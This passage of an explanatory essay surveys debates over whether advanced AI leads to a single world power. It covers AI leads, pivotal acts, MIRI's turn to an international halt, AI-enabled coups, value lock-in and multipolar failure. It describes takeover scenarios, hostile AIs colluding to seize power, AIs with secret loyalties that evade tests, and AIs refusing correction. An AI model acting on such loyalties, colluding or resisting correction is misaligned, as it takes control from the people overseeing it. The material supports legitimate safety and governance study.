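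This picture fits current practice better than Yudkowsky's, since engineers use separate tools to write code, check it and generate training data, and companies train new models without any model rewriting itself. In 2023 Drexler judged that his abstract account fit the AI of the time quite well, although he had not anticipated language models. He did not think services were inherently safe, because they could help people build dangerous agents or empower people who already meant harm.

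His model is a weaker argument against a single winner than it first appears, because it separates recursive improvement from any one agent but still allows one company to own every service in the loop. If the company kept those services to itself, it could gain a decisive lead even though none of its programs had power as a goal.

### How large leads have been

The history of language models has mostly fit Hanson's view. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its competitors took about a year to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, an advance that might have given the company a lasting advantage. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that did about as well on many mathematics and programming tests, and let anyone download it.

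In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their models had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, each scoring 35 points out of 42. Hanson would have expected this tie between competitors who share research, staff and methods.

But OpenAI said that it would not release a model with that mathematical ability for several months. Public releases therefore understate what the leading companies can do, as do comparisons between downloadable models and the best public ones. The gap between released and unreleased models matters most if a company uses an unreleased model to develop the next one. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that finds better algorithms, and reported that the system had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is a case of AI speeding up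 its own development, though a 1% saving is far from a crossover. Companies have since given AI more of their programming and research work.

By the earlier formula, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable when capability doubles every four months. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 16 times as capable. Followers would have to copy much faster to keep the ratio at two.

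The record is therefore strong evidence against the version of the theory where a small team makes a breakthrough that nobody else is close to. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after AI does most AI research, because no company's rivals have yet had to keep up under those conditions. Christiano's view has fared best so far, since worse versions did come first and several companies had them, but close races in the past do not prove that the last stage will also be close.

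### What could still produce one winner

Hanson lists factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Information leaks, shared standards and competitors' need to buy from one another narrow the gap, while early wins that make later ones easier widen it. Yudkowsky added the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. If that speed increases while leaks stop, the gap could widen quickly.

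A leader could stop leaks by keeping its best research AI private and limiting who may use its public models. Imitation might also become harder as the gap grew. Bostrom compared a distant follower to a cyclist too far behind the other riders to be sheltered from the wind. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese company that learns a new method quickly may lack the computers to use it at scale. A leader with superior hacking skills might also sabotage other projects, which would lengthen its lead even if it made no further progress itself.

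A single order could also form if no project were far ahead. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that several hostile AIs developing at the same pace might compromise with one another and take over together, so that humans would face a united opponent.

A government may be the most likely winner. Christiano argued in 2014 that an economically dominant AI company was more likely to have its assets seized than to take over the world's. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a company in private hands. If they are right, one state could end up with the companies' lead even if several of them stay within months of each other.

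## Pivotal acts and the turn to an international ban

A project with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead once, to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and leave everything else to existing governments. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was renamed in 2013, came to call this a pivotal act. The idea keeps the Sysop's most important job, protecting people from the next reckless builder, but drops its supervision of daily life.

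### One task instead of a world order

A 2012 forum argument about CEV shows why it is hard to do that job without a singleton's power. One participant wanted a Friendly AI that would remove threats of extinction and do nothing else until everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed. Another replied that any Friendly AI "has to be a singleton to last for long", because otherwise somebody could build an unfriendly AI to replace it. The limited AI would have to watch everywhere and keep every other AI weaker than itself. It would therefore hold most of a singleton's power but do very little good with it, and would not intervene even if 80% of humanity decided to kill the other 20%.

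Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an act that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until late 2021, researchers also used "pivotal" for catastrophes. The entry keeps the definition strict because people are tempted to stretch it. For example, someone who studies driverless cars and unemployment might argue that the work is pivotal because unemployment strains relations between countries, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. That connection is far too indirect to meet Arbital's standard, and even curing cancer would not qualify.

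In one example of a pivotal act, an AI copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment each day. This would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, but most people use the term more narrowly, to mean an act that does. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, the term spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most people picked it up from context.

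The entry also reuses the deck of cards, this time with red aces as good superintelligences and black aces as bad ones. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50% to 51% would be welcome but not pivotal. The entry treats a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. That is surprising, since a government that reliably stopped dangerous AI would achieve the same thing as an AI that did so.

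Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes the kind of machine that might carry out a pivotal act. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with limited effort. Bostrom called such a machine a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A genie might be easier to build safely because it can ask its users what they mean and needs only enough power for the task. Its builders also have to describe only one task, not everything people value. *Task-directed AGI* suggests this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

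The disadvantage of a genie is moral hazard. Its users can be tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while building it. A genie also puts its programmers back in charge of the world, which CEV was meant to prevent.

Christiano argued in the comments that the restriction would add little safety and make the AI much less competitive. A genie that had to consult people about every important decision would fall behind an AI that predicted their answers and only occasionally checked. He expected most wrong predictions to cause ordinary mistakes that people could correct. Yudkowsky replied that it might be much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito than to get one to predict everything people would think about the long-term effects of AI-made burritos. If Christiano was right, less cautious rivals would outpace a genie,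 which is a serious problem if its purpose is to stop them.

In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. It thought that to reach a good long-run future, humanity would need a stable period in which to think, and that somebody would first have to end the acute risk from AI. MIRI expected this to require technology that people could develop only with AI's help, so it wanted a careful project to build the least capable AI that could do the job. It hoped to advise such a project and was not trying to build the AI itself.

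### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*. It has four premises:

- Alignment has to work on the first critical try. People can learn from mistakes with weak AIs, but a mistake with a sufficiently capable one would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought researchers could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.
- Several groups will be able to build such an AI. He guessed that five others would have the capability two years after the leader. If all the powerful groups held back, weaker ones would eventually get there, because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving.
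- A single unaligned AI at that level is enough for disaster.
- A weak AI can't prevent this. An AI that is harmless because it is weak is also too weak to stop the next builder.

He concluded that the first group to succeed must use its AI to prevent the others from building theirs, so it needs an aligned AI strong enough to do that. His usual example was disabling the world's AI hardware, which he said he did not advocate and used only to show roughly how much power an adequate act would require. Every adequate act he knew of was so far outside acceptable political opinion that he did not want to name a realistic one.

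The case for a pivotal act depends on how much risk the act itself adds. If six groups each run an independent 20% risk of a fatal mistake, the chance that all six avoid one is about 26%. If the first group could stop the other five, the world would face only that group's risk and would have an 80% chance of surviving. But stopping them takes a stronger AI than the group might otherwise build. If the stronger AI raised the group's own risk above about 74%, the world would be safer if the group left its rivals alone.

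Yudkowsky thought that with current methods the risk from any such AI was close to 100%. By that estimate, a pivotal act is necessary but almost certain to fail. *AGI Ruin* mentions one other way to lift the time limit, a complete worldwide halt to progress in AI hardware and software, but does not develop it.

The second premise has held up well, since leading companies have stayed within months of one another. The third is more doubtful, because it assumes that a safe AI could not protect people from a later unsafe one. A reader of the Critch essay discussed below suggested that the leading project could strengthen defences, deter attacks and help others to cooperate, and that it might keep growing faster than its rivals. The reader later conceded that time spent on safety could let a less cautious project overtake it. Yudkowsky's premise therefore holds only if attack is much easier than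 defence, or if reckless projects are much faster than careful ones.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, accepted that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he rejected the idea that the first company to build a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed this, though he thought the successful AI companies did not.

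His main objection is that the plan would do harm years before anyone has such an AI. A company with this plan would have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its staff would come to suspect one another as the team grew and members left for competitors. Rivals would learn of the plan from those who left. They would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would hurry to build their own AI before somebody disabled their project. If the company did build its AI, it would be under pressure to act quickly, before others could stop it.

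The plan could thus increase the danger that justifies it. In the calculation above, if fear of the first group led all six groups to cut corners and each group's risk rose from 20% to 40%, the chance that none made a fatal mistake would fall from 26% to about 5%. The first group's own chance of success would fall from 80% to 60%.

Critch thought the argument for pivotal acts also wrongly assumed that the company must do everything itself. Before it had AGI, the company would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who doubted the danger. These outsiders could then help regulate the technology. Critch was willing for humanity to develop ways of shutting down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objected to AI companies being the ones to plan it.

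Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed an alternative. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safer path, and a pivotal process is a way for many people and institutions to bring it about together. His example was a worldwide "AI immune system", made up of much better computer security and equipment that could shut down machines running rogue AIs. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this system, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it under their own laws. He thought the process would be safer because the change would come gradually, and easier because it would cause less alarm. He left open whether the immune system would be enough to make the world safe.

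### Replies from MIRI

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He suggested that the answer would be a world dictatorship, and that the plan sounded less frightening than his own illustration only because Critch had left the details vague.

This is a good objection to the example. A system that can disable any computer in the world is powerful however many institutions helped to build it. But how it is built still matters. If several states hold separate parts of the system and each can refuse to use its part, no one state can turn it against the rest. A company acting alone would have no such check, and nobody else would have agreed to its plan.

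Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, raised a different problem. He argued that every additional participant adds delay and another point of failure, and he expected cautious projects to be slower than reckless ones even without this. A rule might make each project that obeyed it less likely to cause harm and still leave the world in more danger. He compared this to the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did much more damage than faulty tests would have.

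Bensinger had no objection to discussing pivotal processes, but he did not want people to treat pivotal acts as too shameful to mention. He argued that even someone who saw only a 10% chance that humanity would need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it carefully in advance. He thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be a pivotal process. A commenter on the other side gave a similar figure for planned pivotal acts, and thought the deeper disagreement was over whether many small changes could alter the course of events or only a sudden large one could. A comment on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* also objected that the term itself pushes people towards heroic actions, though people seldom make complex systems safer that way.

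One reader argued that a company's intentions hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would advise it on whether to act alone. That might be true once the company had such an AI, but Critch was concerned about the race before then, when competitors could judge the company only by its stated plans.

The strongest reply to Critch was that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Several commenters agreed with him that acting alone was dangerous but saw no way to persuade governments to act. A year later, MIRI decided to try to persuade them.

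### MIRI changes its strategy

This reversed a position that went back to the institute's beginnings. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had classed both government regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) as negative policies. According to MIRI's later account, its founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The institute turned to alignment in the early 2000s, but for years its leaders still expected that it or a similar group would build the first Friendly AI.

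In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017 and said its senior staff had become more pessimistic about them. The plan to end the period of acute risk with a minimal aligned AI had depended on someone working out how to align such a system.

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted states to be willing to use force against a country that broke it. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that the institute changed course in 2023, making its first objective an international agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI also expected policy and communications to take priority over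 research.

Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the institute aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The following month, Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* that the institute was also making the case for an "off-switch", which would give governments the means to stop AI development even before they had agreed to do so. Critch had similarly wanted humanity to have an emergency shutdown capability. The newsletter also described Bensinger's proposal that the United States lead an alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence rather than race to build it. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling extinction "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

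MIRI's leaders had lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had become slightly more hopeful about governments. The 2024 update attributes their increased hope to much wider and better discussion of extinction risk, including among policymakers. This partly supports Critch's prediction that demonstrations of new capabilities would bring in outside help. MIRI still thought a single unsafe builder would be enough to cause disaster, so somebody had to stop every such builder. It now wanted governments to do this without superhuman AI.

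MIRI's proposal is a pivotal process in Critch's sense, since many states would have to bring it about. But it is much more abrupt than the piecemeal change he had in mind, and MIRI turned to it mainly because the organisation had lost hope in the technical alternative. Bensinger had written in 2022 that he favoured non-adversarial ways to slow the whole field, so the change was less of a break for him than it may look.

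### What a halt would require

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes some of the controls. Governments would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors could monitor and set a low limit on what anyone could own without supervision, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient ways to build AI.

These rules look extreme compared with a training run that uses 100,000 chips, but better methods keep reducing the number needed. If that number halved each year, the same run would need about 100 chips after ten years and about six after fourteen. A limit on chips alone would therefore eventually fail. Yudkowsky had warned in *AGI Ruin* that both hardware and software progress would have to stop. Restricting research would keep the limit effective, but it would require governments to police what people study and publish,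 which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

MIRI's governance researchers published two papers on the subject in 2025. In one, they compared a halt with a US national project, light regulation and a standoff based on threats of sabotage, and preferred the halt. In the other, they drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used in training, track chips and prohibit dangerous research. Much of the draft concerns verification, because the parties would not trust each other. The researchers thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

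### Would the treaty body be a singleton?

A body with authority only over AI would meet neither of Bostrom's definitions of a singleton. It would not control taxation or territory, and it could not stop states from going to war or damaging the climate.

The answer also depends on how the body enforces its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but it cannot force a state to comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world survived that failure, but on MIRI's premises it would not survive one unaligned superintelligence, so an AI treaty has to prevent anyone from building one.

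If the United States and China enforced the ban together, they could probably compel most other countries to obey. But neither could safely compel the other, so this would be a strong treaty and not a singleton. A body that could close data centres in Washington and Beijing against both governments' wishes would be different. Bostrom defines a singleton by its abilities, and such a body could probably also dictate the two countries' taxes and borders, whatever its charter said. The more reliably it could stop every builder, the closer it would come to being a singleton.

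MIRI intends the halt to end once people can build advanced AI safely, and somebody would have to decide when that point had come. If the treaty body then licensed a single project, it would be choosing who built the first superintelligence, and that project's AI could become a singleton even if the treaty body had never been one. If it licensed several, it would have to be confident that none would make a fatal mistake.

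## Lock-in and concentrated power: the case against a singleton

If a halt on AI ended with a single licensed project, the result would depend on whose wishes that project's AI carried out. Early writers on Friendly AI expected the machine to have good values of its own. Many later researchers took on the narrower task of intent alignment, building an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. A singleton built this way would have its operator's values.

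### From good values to obedience

Christiano gave the usual definition of alignment in a 2018 post, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. This goal has practical advantages over Friendly AI. Builders don't have to settle what humanity would want on reflection, and an operator who notices a problem can tell the AI to stop, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values of its own might refuse.

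But the definition places no conditions on the operator, so a dictator's AI could be perfectly aligned with the dictator. This brings back the problem that Yudkowsky designed CEV to solve.

*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, describes how an AI project could become a government. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whose instructions or which constitution it will follow. The obvious arrangement gives the project's board the last word whenever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99% of the economy, the board would control nearly all of it. Whether to hand power back, for example by publishing the model, would also be the board's decision. In MacAskill's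 account, this scenario depends on AI improving its own software quickly and for a long time. With slower progress, other projects would probably have comparable systems before any board gained that much control.

Intent alignment is a matter of degree. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill compared a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which will hit a nail or a head, whichever its holder chooses. He put an AI with entirely its own goals at the other extreme, since it helps people only if they pay it or if it wants to. Today's commercial models fall in between, because they refuse some requests, such as those for the design of smallpox. MacAskill would go further and give AIs broad, uncontroversial concerns for other people's welfare, without having them promote a particular moral view.

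An AI that refused to help overthrow a government would limit what its owner could do with it. However, someone has to decide what the AI refuses, and MacAskill pointed out that a handful of people inside AI companies do so now. Firm refusals also give up some of the safety that made obedience attractive, since an AI that can refuse harmful orders may also refuse legitimate correction.

### Rulers who no longer need people

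Until now, every ruler has needed other people's cooperation. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of them carried out their orders half-heartedly, crowds got in their way, and enough legislators reached the chamber to vote the decree down within hours. Fully obedient soldiers might have kept the legislators out.

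In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways in which AI could remove this check, which Forethought's later essay summarises:

- Leaders could acquire AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the institutions they lead. A president could then replace reluctant officers and officials with machines.
- Builders could give AI systems secret loyalties that tests fail to detect. If those systems went on to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
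- A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

These dangers begin at different levels of AI capability. Personal loyalty becomes dangerous once AI can do the jobs of the soldiers and officials whose refusal would stop a coup, which may not require superintelligence. Exclusive access becomes dangerous when one group's AI outperforms the best human experts and nobody else has anything similar. Close competition between companies therefore reduces the danger of exclusive access but does little about personal loyalty, because a head of state could buy obedient AI systems from any of them.

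A coup in one country doesn't create a singleton unless that country dominates the others. MacAskill worries that both could happen. He thinks that even a democracy could well become autocratic once its rulers no longer need human labour for the economy or the army, so a democratic country's lead in AI could end up in one person's hands. Yudkowsky's argument that power corrupts only humans is no reassurance here, because a human would be giving the orders.

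The suggested safeguards mostly keep any one person from having full control. AI companies could train their systems to obey the law and refuse requests to help with a coup, test them thoroughly for hidden loyalties, and restrict what even senior executives can do with them. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. These measures give little protection unless someone can enforce them against the ruler, for example when a president orders engineers to delete a rule.

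### Power without an expiry date

Past tyrannies have ended, but *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove all the causes that ended them. Foreign armies destroyed some, including Nazi Germany after twelve years. Others changed when a leader died and successors had different ideas. New technology has also favoured new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Many governments fell to rebellions that their own soldiers joined or failed to stop.

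MacAskill prefers to define lock-in by its effect on uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if people could not predict its long-run outcome beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he explains that he doesn't require change to be impossible because rulers who could change their policy but never do also settle the future.

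An institution that wanted to preserve its values would first need an accurate record of them. Written laws leave many cases unclear, but the institution could store an entire AI mind that understands the laws and answers questions about new situations. It could protect this record from errors by keeping several copies and using the version most of them agree on. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, a majority would be wrong there only about 0.001% of the time. Storing the copies in different places would protect the record from fires and earthquakes.

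The harder problem is that an AI has to learn in order to act, and learning might change its goals. For a difficult decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals have had no chance to change. It could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument kept unsettling the copies' goals, the institution could prevent anyone from making it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether. A regime could therefore last even if its values made no sense.

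To resist challengers, the institution would need to control powerful weapons, prevent people from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation, and possibly suppress a few ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider assigning one AI to watch each person, though they don't think a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so constant surveillance would have cost about $88,000 per person per year, several times the average income worldwide. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slower rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years, and at the faster rate it would be below $300 after ten.

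Human-level AI would be enough for all of this, without superintelligence. A dominant institution could use slow and resource-intensive methods of alignment because it could ban competing systems. Progress on alignment, which most safety researchers want, would therefore also supply a tool for permanent tyranny. The researchers concluded that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claimed that this is feasible but said little about how likely it is.

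MacAskill adds two ways a regime could keep its rulers and citizens from changing. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime that could choose the preferences of new citizens, whether AIs or children, would not need to watch them, because they would support it from the start.

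Evidence about past dictators suggests that ending ageing would matter most to a ruler whose AI had already dealt with rivals and rebels. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only about four more years. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The two claims are compatible because most dictators lose power to other people before they die of old age, while the most secure regimes change mainly when the leader dies.

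Even some people who took AI seriously criticised the idea of permanent lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his own argument that this century could be the most important in history, and called his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supplied much of the missing detail. Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its control could not be assumed to last forever. The three researchers accept aliens as an exception, but a tyranny lasting only a million years would still be terrible. The bigger weakness in the case for lock-in is that nobody has built an AI that reliably keeps its goals through long periods of learning, and the three researchers admit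 that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

### Values that nobody should fix

MacAskill doubts that anyone has the right values, the kind that might make their permanent rule a good thing. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that one essay in the series argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target that people would have to aim at deliberately, and that another argues that humanity may well miss it. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflecting on it.

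He thinks the people who gain supreme power would be worse than average because climbing to the top selects for ruthlessness, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He also expects people with total power to reflect less well, because people often reconsider their values when they have to deal with others. He is replying to Habryka's view that a secure dictator with time to think would probably want other people to flourish. Three notorious dictators are a poor sample of everyone who might control an AI project, but the point about losing honest criticism applies to milder rulers too.

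If the most powerful European states of 1700 had been able to enforce their moral views forever, they would probably have made slavery permanent. All of them permitted slavery in their colonies, so the example is a reason not to make any values permanent, even values that many states share. The objection is weaker against a singleton that can revise its values, which CEV was an attempt to design. It is strongest against an obedient AI whose owner is sure of being right.

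### One power or five

MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than one country building it, because even five countries are unlikely to all become authoritarian. A simple calculation shows when dividing power helps. Suppose there are five powers, and each independently has a 10% chance of turning bad. A single power with the same odds would have a 10% chance of ruining the world.

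| Bad powers needed to ruin the world | Risk with five powers |
|---|---|
| Any one | 41% |
| Two | 8.1% |
| Three (a majority) | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% |
| All five | 0.001% |

If each of five powers independently has a 0.1 chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The chance that a majority are bad is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five bad powers: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086. A single power, with the same 0.1 chance of being bad, is safer only if one bad power out of five would be enough to ruin everything.

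In a world of five powers, an engineered plague or an unaligned superintelligence released by one of them may kill everyone, whatever the other four do. But if one power tried to impose a worldwide tyranny, the other four could resist. Someone who mainly fears extinction therefore has reason to want few powers, while someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship has reason to want several.

A power could also oppress its own people without harming anyone else's. If the five are equal in population, on average 10% of the world's people would live under a bad government whether there was one power or five. Dividing power would make it much more likely that some people suffer this but much less likely that everyone does. It would also leave other countries that could offer refuge or an example, although a regime that used AI to lock itself in could probably close its borders and ignore the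 example.

The powers might not fail independently. Suppose that half of each power's 10% risk comes from a common cause that would turn all five bad at once, such as a hidden loyalty in AI systems they all bought from the same company. The risk that a majority turns bad then rises from 0.9% to about 5%, while the risk that at least one does falls from 41% to about 27%, because the failures tend to happen together. Dividing power among five governments that depend on the same AI therefore gives much less protection against a bad majority than the 0.9% figure implies.

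Being in a coalition could also lower each member's risk. MacAskill expects countries that write an AI's constitution together to insist that it must not help any member's leader seize power at home, since none of them wants a partner to become a dictatorship. If any one bad power could ruin the world, five powers would be as safe as one only if this effect cut each member's risk from 10% to about 2%.

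Having several powers stops helping if each is more likely than not to be bad. If each has a 60% chance of being bad, a majority of five would be bad 68% of the time, which is worse than having one power. This makes it hard to use the calculation alongside MacAskill's claim that any single actor probably has the wrong values. His argument about values depends on rivals criticising each other, compromising and learning, which the calculation leaves out.

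### The long reflection

If nobody's values are ready to be made permanent, people need time to improve them. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. It could then spend as long as it needed working out what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. Ord and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. Even several centuries would be a tiny part of the millions of years that might follow.

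Somebody would have to protect the reflection while it lasted, because a single group could end it for everyone by settling distant stars or building an unbeatable AI. Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and to limit competition between values. Such a power would have much of what makes a singleton dangerous. MacAskill recognised this tension in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He called it the lock-in paradox, because people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else.

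Waiting without any such protection would eventually fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will enter one sooner or later. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% over a thousand years. They suggest an institution that would resist all change except through processes its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders could make it last only a few decades at first and extend it gradually as they became surer of what they wanted.

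MacAskill has since moved towards more specific ways of keeping options open. He calls his goal "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards a good future without having chosen one in advance. His model is the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which established a way of making decisions and left room for experiments.

One measure MacAskill proposes in the Forethought essay is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, after which people would have to approve them again. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should naturally expire after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements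 came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He adds that a law's term could depend on the amount of computing done instead of the calendar, which makes sense if AI could pack a century of change into a few years.

He would also delay claims on resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it first could outgrow all the others without fighting a war. States could agree that large claims will require international approval once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's.

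An expiry date works only if somebody can enforce it. Countries of similar strength can hold one another to an agreement, but a board that controlled the only superintelligence could renew its own term whenever it liked. Intelsat is a reassuring precedent partly because refusing to renegotiate it could not have given anyone control of the world. AI might help with enforcement, since a system that could enforce a permanent constitution could also enforce a temporary one. The parties would have to build it that way before any of them was strong enough to refuse.

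### What defenders of a singleton can answer

MacAskill called the opposing position "not an insane view" when he spoke to Wiblin. He accepted that if a single bad actor among many could cause extinction, it might be safest to have only a few powerful actors, or even one.

Defenders can also reply that dispersed power doesn't prevent lock-in. MacAskill's own essay on path-dependence describes several ways it could happen without a global ruler. A single country could use AGI to make its regime permanent and keep its share of world power indefinitely. Two countries could sign a treaty that AIs in both armies would enforce forever. If people could choose their children's values, they might make the moral opinions of their own time permanent without a dictator forcing them to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that if many groups sent settlers into space in different directions, global coordination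 could become permanently impossible, which they also count as lock-in. People might also gradually lose control through competition, without anyone deciding that they should.

These possibilities show that several powers are not enough to prevent lock-in, but not that a single power would do better. Several permanent regimes would probably differ from one another, and some might be good, whereas a single bad regime would leave no alternative.

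The other main reply is Bostrom's suggestion that a good singleton could protect variety. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a regime able to prevent every revolution could still let its people change it by voting. People would have to trust it to keep counting their votes when it could safely ignore them. An AI-enforced constitution might make it very hard for the regime to stop honoring votes, but only if its founders chose to include that protection. Rival powers that each feared another might win would have more reason to include it than a project that already controlled the world. The safest way to create a singleton may therefore be by agreement among several powers while they are still roughly equal.

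## How a world of many powers could fail

Dividing power makes it less likely that one bad ruler will decide the future for everyone, but it leaves rivals free to compete in ways that hurt them all. Much of the work by researchers who came to expect several centres of power describes how such a world could go wrong without anyone seizing control.

### More than one person and one machine

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treated every use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine. They sorted cases by the number of people and the number of AI systems, always giving the people first:

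- Single/single: one person gives instructions to one AI.
- Single/multi: one person runs several AIs.
- Multi/single: several people share one AI.
- Multi/multi: many people use AIs of their own, which then have to deal with one another.

A company or government counts as one person here if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one.

Most safety research, including work on intent alignment, has dealt with the single/single case. If that research succeeded completely, two countries with a border dispute could each have an AI that did exactly what its government wanted. Each government would become better at pursuing its side, and they could still go to war. An AI could also obey a factory owner perfectly while the factory polluted other people's drinking water.

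Critch and Krueger did not expect single/single arrangements to last. Their "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI, other people will have strong incentives to join in. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the AI's makers may fall out over how to use it once they see what it can do. The makers can profit by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. The close races between AI companies fit this prediction better than the early expectation that one project would pull away, although a leader that kept its best system secret could delay the spread.

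Critch and Krueger left open whether people could manage the result without new technical tools. As a hopeful example, they pointed to the engineers who agreed on the internet's shared protocols without any formal hierarchy. As a warning, they cited the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs owned by rival firms reacted to one another. Each program could have been doing what its owner intended. They advised studying multi/multi problems before the world becomes so unstable that people need the answers.

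### Racing to be first

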